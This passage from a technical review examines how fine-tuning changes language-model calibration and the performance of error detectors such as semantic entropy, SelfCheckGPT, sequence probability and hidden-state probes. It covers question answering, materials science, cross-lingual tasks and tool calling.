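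The researchers asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 36.0% of the claims after standard fine-tuning and 56.2% after Recall Rewrite. These shares and the published counts imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, largely because the model declined to answer 252 times instead of four. Training the model on its own answers, an older approach, did not help because those answers also contained errors.

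A separate experiment varied only the share of known facts in the training answers. All three datasets had the same prompts and the same numbers of answers and refusals.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Supported claims in biographies | Refusals, out of 500 | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 |

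The results were about as bad with half of the claims unknown as with all of them unknown, whereas the 2024 study found a linear relation. The large change in refusals is also hard to explain by interference alone, because the number of refusals in training stayed the same. This change suggests that unfamiliar facts teach a model to answer when it doesn't know, as Gekhman and colleagues thought.

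*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps doubtful claims in the data but limits the model's confidence in them. At tokens that state a poorly supported fact, it adds a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the reference token. If the penalty has half the weight of the ordinary loss at that token, the combined loss is lowest at $p = 0.67$. CogCalib does the reverse, limiting confidence only on familiar examples.

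The two methods address different problems. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, all with a confidence of 0.95, and gets 80 right. After training on new facts, it answers with a confidence of 0.72 and gets 70 right. Its ECE drops from 0.15 to 0.02, but it makes 30 errors instead of 20. The same data can therefore improve calibration and add errors. No study described here shows both effects in one model, because Gekhman, Kaplan and their colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, and Wang and colleagues did not track facts the model knew before training. Calibration may also improve before the damage to accuracy appears, in which case stopping training early could preserve much of the improvement.

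### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target so that training no longer pushes probabilities all the way to 1. It takes a small share $\beta$ of the target away from the right token and spreads it evenly over all $K$ possible tokens. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \Bigl[(1-\beta)\,t_k + \frac{\beta}{K}\Bigr],$$

which is zero for the right token when

$$p_y = 1 - \beta + \frac{\beta}{K}.$$

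With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.925 for four options and at almost exactly 0.9 for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Above that confidence, training pushes the probability back down. This target depends only on $\beta$ and $K$, so it will not match the model's accuracy unless the developer chooses $\beta$ well. The target also applies to each token separately, so the sequence probability of a longer answer will be much lower.

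Instruction tuning usually raises ECE. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, measured how label smoothing affects this by training three models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at $\beta = 0.1$. These are the results on MMLU.

| Training data | Model | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with | ECE, without | ECE, with |
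|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
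| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.353 | 0.016 |

ECE fell in all nine cases, and accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. The benefit was much smaller in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probabilities enough to become overconfident, because the length of its hidden states limits the size of its token scores. Smoothing can't help a model that is already underconfident. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this explanation well, since it is small, has the largest vocabulary and improved the most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's cap on token scores, but a cap should make concentrated probabilities harder to reach, so the cause remains uncertain.

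Smoothing every example can also hurt learning. In Wang's experiments, smoothing or similar penalties lowered accuracy on other tasks when used on unknown medical examples but not on known ones, so CogCalib applies them selectively.

Label smoothing can improve calibration but make ranking worse, which is the bigger concern for error detection. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found this in image models in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. To keep errors to 1% of the images it accepted, every model trained with smoothing had to reject nearly all images.

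Label smoothing makes right and wrong answers harder to separate because of how it changes the gradient. With four options and $\beta = 0.1$, it lowers the target for the right option from 1 to 0.925 and raises the target for each wrong option from 0 to 0.025. This holds down the score of the model's top choice when that choice is right and raises it slightly when it is wrong, so right answers lose more confidence than wrong ones. Xia and colleagues largely repaired the ranking by normalising the scores after training. Their main tests did not involve language models, so the size of the effect in language models is uncertain. CogCalib could have the same problem, since it limits confidence on examples the model tends to get right. Wang and colleagues reported its ECE but not its AUROC.

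Ordinary fine-tuning can make confidence better or worse at ranking outputs by quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence measures on six models and three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics). It scored each ranking from 0, for a random order, to 1, for a perfect order by quality. After fine-tuning, this score was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of measure, model and task and better in 104, with 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements statistically significant. Some of these changes may have occurred because the original models had not yet learned to produce the kind of output each task required. Between the first and last passes through the training data, the score fell in 110 combinations, but only two of those declines were significant. Confidence also shifted with an output's similarity to the training data, regardless of the output's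 quality, as the gradient argument predicts.

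## Question answering: detectors tested before and after fine-tuning

In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same error detectors on the same short factual questions before and after fine-tuning. Most of the detectors worked better afterwards.

### The experiment

The study fine-tuned each of three instruct models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, separately on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SQuAD. The models had to answer questions in the first two datasets from memory, while SQuAD supplied a passage containing the answer. Each low-rank training run made one pass through 2,500 questions. The test used about 2,000 other questions from the same dataset.

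Besides LoRA, the researchers tried two variants of it, PiSSA and DoRA. PiSSA starts its small added matrices from the main components of the original weights. DoRA splits the weights into magnitude and direction and uses the small matrices to change the direction. The researchers also fine-tuned all the weights in one configuration for each model and question set.

Seven detectors used only the model's answers and probabilities. Three compare ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0: semantic entropy; SelfCheckGPT, which counts how many samples support the main answer; and degree of uncertainty, which measures how closely the samples are connected. Sequence probability and perplexity measure confidence in an answer. The other two are mean token entropy and predictive entropy, which averages the negative log probability of sampled answers. GPT-5-mini marked the answers right or wrong,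 and in a sample of 100 it agreed with the majority of five human markers on 99.

Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points on average, but AUROC often rose by much more. The table shows results for Mistral 7B, with the fine-tuned figures averaged over LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA.

| Detector | TriviaQA: original | TriviaQA: fine-tuned | NQ-Open: original | NQ-Open: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.787 | 0.882 | 0.705 | 0.770 |
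| SelfCheckGPT | 0.797 | 0.901 | 0.736 | 0.791 |
| Degree of uncertainty | 0.824 | 0.897 | 0.758 | 0.775 |
| Sequence probability | 0.757 | 0.869 | 0.679 | 0.786 |
| Perplexity | 0.719 | 0.818 | 0.650 | 0.732 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.740 | 0.778 | 0.668 | 0.702 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.745 | 0.798 | 0.666 | 0.719 |

Averaged in the same way, the scores of the agreement and confidence detectors improved for every model and on every question set. The gains ranged from less than 0.01, which could easily be noise, to 0.14 for SelfCheckGPT with Qwen on SQuAD. The SQuAD gains are less certain than the others because the models got about 90% of those questions right, leaving only about 200 errors to detect.

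Mean token entropy was less reliable. Its AUROC rose in Mistral but fell by about 0.02 in both Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA, and by 0.004 in Llama and 0.039 in Qwen on NQ-Open. On SQuAD it rose in all three models, while predictive entropy got worse in two.

For Llama on TriviaQA, the agreement detectors also improved at sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8, and semantic entropy and sequence probability improved with smaller and larger LoRA matrices. Hu and colleagues report that full fine-tuning produced the same pattern in all nine combinations of model and question set. The pattern therefore seems to come from training on the task rather than from LoRA.

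The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which tracks the share of flagged answers that are wrong. The gains were less consistent by this measure. With Qwen on NQ-Open, for example, the AUPR of semantic entropy fell from 0.877 to between 0.854 and 0.862, although its AUROC rose slightly. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but AUPR tends to fall when a model makes fewer of them, even if the detector ranks answers equally well.

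Dropping the questions that a model declined to answer may have inflated some of the AUROC gains. The original Llama declined 106 of the 1,805 NQ-Open questions, but after LoRA it declined only three, so its test gained about a hundred questions. Its answers to these were probably often wrong and easy to flag. If these wrong answers made up a tenth of all errors and a detector scored 0.95 on them and 0.72 on the rest, its AUROC would be 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.743, a gain of 0.023 with no improvement on the other questions. The change in refusals can't explain the largest gains in the table, because the original Mistral declined only one TriviaQA question.

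### Why uniform answers might help

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to answers that vary less in form. An instruct model may answer one question with a name and the next with a full sentence. After fine-tuning on short reference answers, it nearly always gives a short phrase, so the remaining differences between its answers are more likely to be factual.

Extra details can split a correct answer into several clusters, even though semantic entropy is meant to ignore wording. Suppose a model is asked ten times who painted *Guernica*. It answers "Picasso" six times, adds the year three times and adds the city once. "Picasso, in 1937" implies "Picasso", but the reverse isn't true, so a clustering model that requires answers to imply each other finds groups of six, three and one, with an entropy of 0.90. If the model gives only the name, the entropy drops to 0. On a question where its answers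 vary between Braque, Miró and Dalí, shorter answers would still disagree. Fine-tuning that shortens answers would then lower the entropy of right answers more than that of wrong ones, making errors easier to detect, whereas the repetition after preference training hid them.

Sequence probability has a similar problem with length. Half of the original Llama's NQ-Open answers had between 7 and 16 tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a 7-token answer would have a sequence probability of 0.48 and a 16-token answer 0.19. After LoRA, the middle half of answers had four to six tokens, and the range would be only 0.66 to 0.53. In all three models, sequence probability improved more than perplexity, which corrects for length, on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. We would expect this if uneven length had been part of the problem.

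The results for token entropy fit this account less well. In an earlier version of the paper, Hu and colleagues suggested that token entropy is weak because it also reflects choices of vocabulary and sentence structure. But if fine-tuning makes those choices more uniform, token entropy should improve too.

### Asking for short answers without training

A developer can also get short answers by putting worked examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. To separate the effect of the short format from the effect of training, Hu and colleagues gave the original Llama ten short-answer examples for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and five for SQuAD. The table shows answer lengths in tokens.

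| Question set | Measure | Original | Few-shot prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mean length | 7.1 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| TriviaQA | Standard deviation | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| NQ-Open | Mean length | 11.9 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| NQ-Open | Standard deviation | 5.0 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| SQuAD | Mean length | 9.3 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| SQuAD | Standard deviation | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

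On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the prompt shortened the average answer but did not make lengths more uniform, and the agreement detectors got slightly worse. Their average AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.833 on TriviaQA and from 0.727 to 0.709 on NQ-Open. On SQuAD, where the model can copy a phrase from the passage, the prompt did make lengths more uniform. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.715 to 0.767, and that of degree of uncertainty rose from 0.713 to 0.765. The researchers conclude that detection improves when answers become more uniform in form, and that shorter answers alone are not enough.

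The control is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out length as an explanation. The prompt shortened the average NQ-Open answer by only one token, while LoRA shortened it by almost seven, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of equally short answers. The longest NQ-Open answer was 20 tokens for the original model and 39 with the prompt, which suggests that the two runs had different length limits. A lower limit would have reduced the original model's standard deviation. The figures also describe one model's variation across the whole test set, whereas agreement detectors measure variation between ten answers to the same question.

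Uniform length can't be the whole explanation either. On SQuAD, the prompt made lengths more uniform than LoRA did, but LoRA raised semantic entropy more, to about 0.80. Training on the task seems to also have had an effect.

In experiments by Li and colleagues on the same three question sets, ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in eight of nine combinations, though three of these gains were 0.005 or less. This broadly supports the direction of Hu's result. But training on varied wording, in the form of paraphrases, usually raised AUROC even more, which further complicates the account. Perhaps paraphrases do little harm because the clustering model can recognise them as equivalent, whereas extra details split clusters, but neither study tested this.

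### Individual errors and old cutoffs

One SQuAD question shows how a detector can improve while the answer stays wrong. Asked when income inequality began to rise in the United States, the original Llama answered "After the 1970s", which was marked wrong because the reference answer was the 1970s. SelfCheckGPT gave this answer an uncertainty of only 0.02. After PiSSA training, the model gave the same answer, but SelfCheckGPT gave it an uncertainty of 0.67, high enough to flag.

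An earlier version of the paper followed many such cases by taking errors with below-median uncertainty in the original Llama and checking what happened to them after training. On TriviaQA with semantic entropy, LoRA corrected 30% of these errors and moved another 41% above the fine-tuned model's median, leaving 29% wrong and still hard to detect. These figures probably overstate the benefit because the researchers selected errors with low uncertainty scores, some of which would have risen on a second measurement even without training. A fair count would also include errors that moved in the opposite direction.

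The revised paper compares all errors and finds a smaller effect. With sequence probability as the uncertainty measure, 34.7% of Llama's errors on NQ-Open had below-median uncertainty before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning lowered this share by at most 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning with PiSSA raised the share of correct answers with below-median uncertainty from 65.1% to 72.7%.

These comparisons reset the cutoff to each model's median score, so they don't show whether a cutoff chosen before fine-tuning would still work. Before fine-tuning, many uncertainty scores were close to the bottom of the scale, and training spread them upward. An unchanged cutoff could therefore catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. In their revised paper, Hu and colleagues explicitly decline to call the effect an improvement in calibration.

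### Refitted probes

Linear probes on hidden states gave mixed results. The researchers trained a new probe on every layer of each model and used validation questions to choose the best layer. On TriviaQA, the probes did as well or better after fine-tuning. On NQ-Open they did worse in all three models, and on SQuAD the result depended on the model.

On NQ-Open, fine-tuning made errors easier to detect from the answers but harder to detect with a linear probe of the hidden states. Hu and colleagues suggest that training moved information about uncertainty out of a form the probe can detect and into the model's outputs. The information may still be in the hidden states, where a nonlinear classifier might have found it.

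The probe's position could also explain part of the drop. The probe read the hidden state at the second-to-last token of each answer, which may be an unimportant word in a full sentence but part of a name in a two-word answer. Orgad and colleagues had earlier found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads, so a change in answer format can change the result even if the model still represents its errors in the same way. Searching over token positions as well as layers would make the comparison fairer.

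The study also did not probe the fully fine-tuned models or test frozen probes. All three models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and most answers were a few words long. The training and test questions came from the same set, so the results can't show how the detectors perform on questions from outside it.

### A second test, including unfamiliar questions

An older study, *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo, 2024), allows some of these comparisons for different models. It tested Llama 2 and Gemma before and after ordinary LoRA training on TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. Its Llama 2 results show a different pattern from Hu's.

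| Question set | Llama 2 model | Accuracy (%): before | After | Semantic entropy AUROC: before | After | Token entropy AUROC: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 7B | 83.5 | 92.5 | 0.747 | 0.689 | 0.581 | 0.625 |
| CoQA | 13B | 85.5 | 94.1 | 0.711 | 0.691 | 0.603 | 0.630 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 70.5 | 65.3 | 0.832 | 0.837 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| TriviaQA | 13B | 76.1 | 69.7 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.798 | 0.826 |

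Token entropy improved in all four rows, and in Gemma 2B on both question sets. Semantic entropy got worse on CoQA and barely changed on TriviaQA. Several design differences could explain the contrast with Hu's results. Krishnan and colleagues started from what they call pre-trained models instead of instruct versions, trained them for three passes, and sampled only five answers at a temperature of 0.3. At such a low temperature, a fine-tuned model may repeat the same answer too often for semantic entropy to be informative.

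The drop on CoQA could also come from a change in the kinds of errors the model makes. Fine-tuning cut the 7-billion-parameter model's error rate from 16.5% to 7.5%, and most of the errors it removed may have been ones where the sampled answers had disagreed.

Krishnan and colleagues also tested the smaller Llama on the question set it had not trained on, to compare two training methods. We can also compare these results with the original model's. After training on CoQA, all four detectors did worse on TriviaQA than before any fine-tuning. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.832 to 0.787, perplexity's from 0.822 to 0.785, predictive entropy's from 0.819 to 0.753 and token entropy's from 0.769 to 0.720. Training on TriviaQA lowered semantic entropy's score on CoQA from 0.747 to 0.715, while the other three detectors' scores changed by less than 0.015.

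This result is the best reason here to doubt that Hu's gains extend beyond the training task. It covers only one model, and without knowing that model's accuracy on the unfamiliar questions, we can't tell how much its mix of errors changed. Still, a developer who tested the model only on familiar questions would have missed these declines.

Krishnan and colleagues' own method trains uncertainty directly. Let $W$ be the positions where the model's most likely token is wrong and $C$ those where it is right. If $p_i$ is the probability of that token and $H_i$ is the token entropy, the loss is

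$$L = -\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} p_i \log(\tanh H_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}(1-p_i)\log(1-\tanh H_i).$$

The function tanh maps entropy to a scale from 0 to 1. The first sum penalises low entropy on wrong tokens, and the second penalises high entropy on right ones. On CoQA, training with these penalties raised semantic entropy's AUROC for the smaller Llama to 0.774, above its value for both the original model and ordinary fine-tuning. When the model trained on CoQA was tested on TriviaQA, token entropy's AUROC was also higher than the original model's, at 0.827, but semantic entropy's was 0.815, still below the original 0.832.

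### Names and numbers in materials science

Questions in technical fields often need different kinds of answers from trivia questions, including numbers. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) tested 25 models on four materials-science tasks in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, with more than 200 base and fine-tuned configurations in total. They ran each question ten times at a temperature of 0.1 and measured response entropy, which treats every distinct output as a separate answer.

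Two tasks required names or categories as answers. In one, models completed facts from a knowledge graph, such as a property or application of a material. In the other, they assigned compounds to one of seven crystal systems. Before fine-tuning, models had low accuracy and high response entropy on both. Fine-tuning reduced entropy by 25% to 99% and raised accuracy substantially. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, the best model on the knowledge-graph task, rose from about 5% to 68%.

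More consistent answers are not necessarily easier to monitor. On the knowledge-graph task, fine-tuning lowered the entropy of Zephyr-7B's responses by 99%, but the model still got 43% of the questions wrong. With so little variation, entropy could probably catch few of those errors. Venugopal and colleagues suggest using high entropy as a warning on such tasks, but they compared average entropy and accuracy across models. They did not measure whether entropy separated right from wrong answers within one model.

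The other two tasks were to predict the numerical values of a material's band gap (an electronic property measured in electronvolts) and its dielectric constant. The original models often gave nearly the same wrong number every time, which the paper calls "confident hallucination". Fine-tuning made the predictions more accurate, but it raised entropy in some models and lowered it in others. For band gaps, entropy rose by 99% in GPT-4o and fell by 92% in Zephyr-7B. For dielectric constants, it rose by 480% in Llama 3 70B and fell by 50% in Llama 3 8B.

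Response entropy works poorly for numerical answers because it ignores how far apart they are. Ten different predictions between 1.50 and 1.59 electronvolts have the same entropy as ten spread between 0 and 8, although the first set may be accurate enough to use. Grouping answers by meaning wouldn't solve this, since 1.52 and 1.53 are different claims. A monitor could use the standard deviation of the predictions instead, but that would still miss a model that repeats one wrong number.

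Hidden states might offer another way to check a model's answers. Venugopal and colleagues trained probes to predict the property itself from the hidden states of fine-tuned models. For band gaps, the probes were about as accurate as the written answers, or more accurate, in all three model families tested. For dielectric constants, the probes' errors were about three times as large as those of the written answers. A developer could flag answers that differ greatly from the probe's prediction, at least for band gaps, but the study did not test this.

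### When fine-tuning raises entropy

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model more certain of its answers. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects. They then tested each model on 100 questions in each of six other languages. Every question had four options, so the entropy of the model's answer probabilities could range from 0 to 2 bits.

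The two GPT-OSS models, which started with low accuracy, became more certain. The larger model's average entropy fell by 0.34 bits and its accuracy rose by 33.5 percentage points. The smaller model's entropy fell by 0.63 bits and its accuracy rose by 22 points. The researchers think that training mainly taught these models the answer format, because prompting the original models to reason before answering produced similar gains. But the same training raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average entropy by 0.42 bits and its accuracy by only 1.3 points.

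| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 37% | 42% | +1.05 |
| Maltese | 54% | 61% | +0.80 |
| Hebrew | 81% | 81% | +0.21 |
| Japanese | 84% | 82% | +0.21 |
| Korean | 90% | 89% | +0.13 |
| French | 91% | 90% | +0.11 |

Haj Ahmed and colleagues describe this as interference that spread the probabilities of an already well-calibrated model without favouring the right answers. But they did not compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, and entropy rose most in the languages where the model made the most errors. The change might therefore help a monitor that handles all six languages together, because questions in Amharic would look more uncertain relative to those in French. The study reports no AUROC, so it is unknown whether entropy also became better at separating right from wrong answers within Amharic. A developer who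 kept an entropy cutoff chosen before training would probably see many more warnings in Amharic and Maltese, on both right and wrong answers.

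## Tool calling: probes on general and specialised models

Probes refitted after a model was fine-tuned for question answering did better on some question sets and worse on others. One study of tool calling found a more consistent difference, with probes separating wrong calls from correct ones less well in models trained specially for the task. But the specialised and general models also made different kinds of errors, which could explain much of the difference.

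A model that can call tools receives the user's request along with a list of functions, each with its name, description and arguments. If a function fits, the model writes a call such as `get_forecast(city="Oslo", days=3)`, and the surrounding software runs it. A wrong call can do more damage than a wrong sentence, because it may delete a file or transfer money before anyone reads the call.

### How the study labelled errors and fitted probes

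In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on 750 requests each from the benchmark in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). Of these, 400 offered one Python function, 200 offered several Python functions to choose from, 100 used Java and 50 used JavaScript. The benchmark's checker breaks each call into its function name, arguments and values, then compares them with the accepted answers.

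The researchers used the checker to sort wrong calls into six kinds: wrong values, missing arguments, unnecessary calls, invented names, type errors and syntax errors. In the forecast example, `days=5` would be a wrong value, and `days="3"` would be a type error because the quotation marks turn the number into text.

They recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of the call, at every fifth layer. For each of these layers in each model, they trained a separate linear probe on 70% of the calls, treating all six kinds of error as one class, and tested it on the other 30%. The main analysis left out models that got about 20% or more of the requests wrong.

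Probes on most of the remaining models had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers, with the best results in the middle and late layers. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with about 8 billion. Perplexity did worse, averaging 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones.

Perplexity is poorly suited to tool calls, however. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, found an average token probability of 0.97 on the same benchmark, compared with 0.71 on ordinary questions. Brackets and argument names are highly predictable, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the uncertainty of the few that matter. Suppose a 30-token call has one token with a probability of 0.6, a 10-token call has one with 0.8, and every other token has 0.999. The longer call contains the more doubtful token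 but has the lower perplexity, 1.018 compared with 1.023. Summing the negative log probabilities instead gives 0.54 for the longer call and 0.23 for the shorter one, which correctly ranks the longer call as more uncertain.

In Ye's tests, this sum had an AUROC of 0.76 on four Python tasks combined, and the average had 0.71. On requests with a single Python function, the average scored 0.76, compared with the 0.62 that Yeats and colleagues found for perplexity in their smaller models. The two studies used different models and mixes of requests, but probes may have a smaller lead over token probabilities than the perplexity baseline suggests.

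Repeated sampling can also work as well as probes. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained classifiers on the last layer of three models. The classifiers identified wrong calls with 73% to 86% accuracy, while checking whether three runs agreed was about 94% accurate. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear advantage for semantic entropy over the summed score.

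### The comparison between general and tool-tuned models

Yeats and colleagues divided nine models of about 8 billion parameters into five general instruct models and four trained specifically on tool calls. Probes on the general models scored about 0.05 higher on average. The researchers then compared Meta's general assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Nous Research's Hermes-3, which they class as tool-tuned.

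| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Hermes-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls | 53.1% | 83.6% |
| Probe AUROC | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| False alarms when the probe catches 90% of errors | 15% to 35% | 50% to 60% |

Hermes-3 wouldn't necessarily be the worse choice, despite its false-alarm rates. If these rates held across all 750 requests, a developer would have to check roughly 380 to 460 flagged calls from Llama and 420 to 490 from Hermes-3. The probe would miss about 35 of Llama's errors but only 12 of Hermes-3's, because Hermes-3 makes far fewer errors.

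Hermes-3's false-alarm rate was also typical for its size. In the main analysis, models of about 8 billion parameters averaged 50% to 60% in the later layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the exception, and it was left out of the main analysis because it got 47% of the requests wrong.

The paper calls this pair a controlled experiment because both models come from the same base model. But the pair compares two post-training recipes, because Hermes-3 is not a specialised version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes a "generalist instruct and tool use model" trained from Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Tool use, agents and document retrieval together made up only 4.3% of the supervised training tokens.

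### Different kinds of error

The paper's breakdown of errors gives another reason for caution. Converted from percentages into counts out of 750 requests, the errors were as follows.

| Kind of error | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Hermes-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Type error | 278 | 38 |
| Wrong value | 54 | 44 |
| Syntax error | 12 | 0 |
| Invented name | 6 | 16 |
| Unnecessary call | 2 | 12 |
| Missing argument | 0 | 13 |
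| Total | 352 | 123 |

Type errors make up 79% of the errors made by Llama, the general model, and 31% of those made by Hermes-3, the specialised model. Excluding type errors, Hermes-3 made slightly more errors than Llama, 85 compared with 74.

This difference affects AUROC directly. If a share $\pi_k$ of a model's errors is of kind $k$, a randomly chosen error is of that kind with probability $\pi_k$. When the probe compares every kind of error with the same set of correct calls, the overall score is therefore a weighted mean,

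$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_k \pi_k A_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the AUROC for errors of kind $k$ alone.

To illustrate with invented values, suppose AUROC was 0.95 for type errors and 0.75 for all other errors in both models. The general model would score 0.79 × 0.95 + 0.21 × 0.75 = 0.91, and the specialised one 0.31 × 0.95 + 0.69 × 0.75 = 0.81. The gap of 0.10 would come entirely from the error mix, since each kind of error would be equally easy to detect in both models.

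The actual gap is larger, about 0.15 between the midpoints of the two ranges. AUROCs of 0.99 for type errors and 0.68 for the rest would reproduce both midpoints, but the paper doesn't give the AUROC for each kind of error in these two models, so the true values could be quite different.

Ye's benchmark provides a real example of the effect. The researchers added requests that no available function could serve and kept those for which a model wrote a call anyway. This added wrong calls but left the correct ones unchanged. With the same models and monitors, the AUROC of the summed score rose from 0.77 on single-function Python requests alone to 0.81 with the added requests, and that of P(True) rose from 0.69 to 0.76.

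The mix of errors can also affect which monitor looks best. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied calls that models made when no tool fitted the request. With each monitor set to block 5% of necessary calls, output entropy stopped 35% of these inappropriate calls, and a trained probe stopped 56%. On a second benchmark, entropy stopped only 15%, probably because the models generated the text of such calls with little uncertainty.

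Llama's type errors may be easy to detect. Yeats and colleagues generated the calls with vLLM, whose guide *Tool Calling* lists a known issue in which Llama models can write an argument in the wrong format, such as a list as text. If most of the 278 errors come from a habit like this, a probe could find many of them by recognising functions that take such arguments, without needing any more general sign that the call was wrong.

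Developers also need a probe less for type errors, because ordinary software can check each argument against the function's description. A newer version of the vLLM guide recommends other calling modes when arguments must match that description. Type checks can't catch a wrong value of the right type, so a probe is more useful for those errors.

### The programming language as a clue

A probe might also use the programming language to predict errors. Hermes-3 got 63 of the 150 Java and JavaScript requests wrong, but only 60 of the 600 Python requests. A rule that flagged every Java and JavaScript call, and nothing else, would catch 51.2% of its errors and flag 13.9% of its correct calls. For a rule with only two possible scores,

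$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{0.512 - 0.139}{2} = 0.69.$$

Llama also got 63 of the 150 Java and JavaScript requests wrong, but it failed on 289 of the Python ones, so the same rule would score 0.48 for Llama. The language is therefore a much more useful clue for a probe on Hermes-3 than for one on Llama, where it gives almost no help. This can't explain why Llama's probe did better, but part of the 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes-3 could come from recognising the language.

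The language could explain part of the difference between the two groups. The rule's AUROC, calculated from the published accuracies, averages 0.73 for the five general models and 0.70 for the four tool-tuned ones, a gap about half as large as the one between their probes. Type errors explain little of the difference, since they make up about 30% of errors in both groups. The groups also differ in their base models, as at least three of the four tool-tuned models come from Llama and none of the general ones do.

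Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some kinds of error, such as wrong values, and tested them on others, such as type errors. For many of the models, the probes still had an AUROC above 0.75. They take this as evidence that the probes had learned general features of incorrect calls. But a probe that recognised Java and JavaScript would also pass this test if both sets of errors were concentrated in those languages.

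### Fewer errors to train a probe on

The general model, Llama, makes almost three times as many errors as Hermes-3, so its probe has more errors to learn from. The 70% of the data used for training contained about 246 wrong calls from Llama and 86 from Hermes-3. Each probe fits 4,096 weights, one for each number in the hidden state. With so many weights, a probe can separate a small training set using accidental patterns, and this is more likely when there are fewer examples of errors. The Hermes-3 probe could therefore do worse on new calls even if the model's hidden states carried just as much information.

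The 525 training calls here exceed the 128 to 256 labelled answers that were enough in the tests by Srey and colleagues, but only about one in six of Hermes-3's calls was wrong. The study did not measure the effect of sample size by training Llama's probe on fewer calls.

The test sets were also small. With about 37 wrong calls to test on, an AUROC near 0.78 has a standard error of roughly 0.05 by a common approximation. For Llama, which had about 106 wrong calls, the standard error is roughly 0.02. Random variation in which calls were tested is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in the paired comparison. The gap of 0.05 between the two groups is less certain, because each of the nine models had only about 25 to 37 wrong calls in its test set.

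Yeats and colleagues also ran five models on 35,781 further Python requests from Glaive, a public dataset of function calls. Two were general models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three were tuned for tool calling (Hermes-2 Pro, Hermes-3 and xLAM-2-8b). The probes had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98. Probes trained and tested only on wrong values did slightly worse but stayed within this range.

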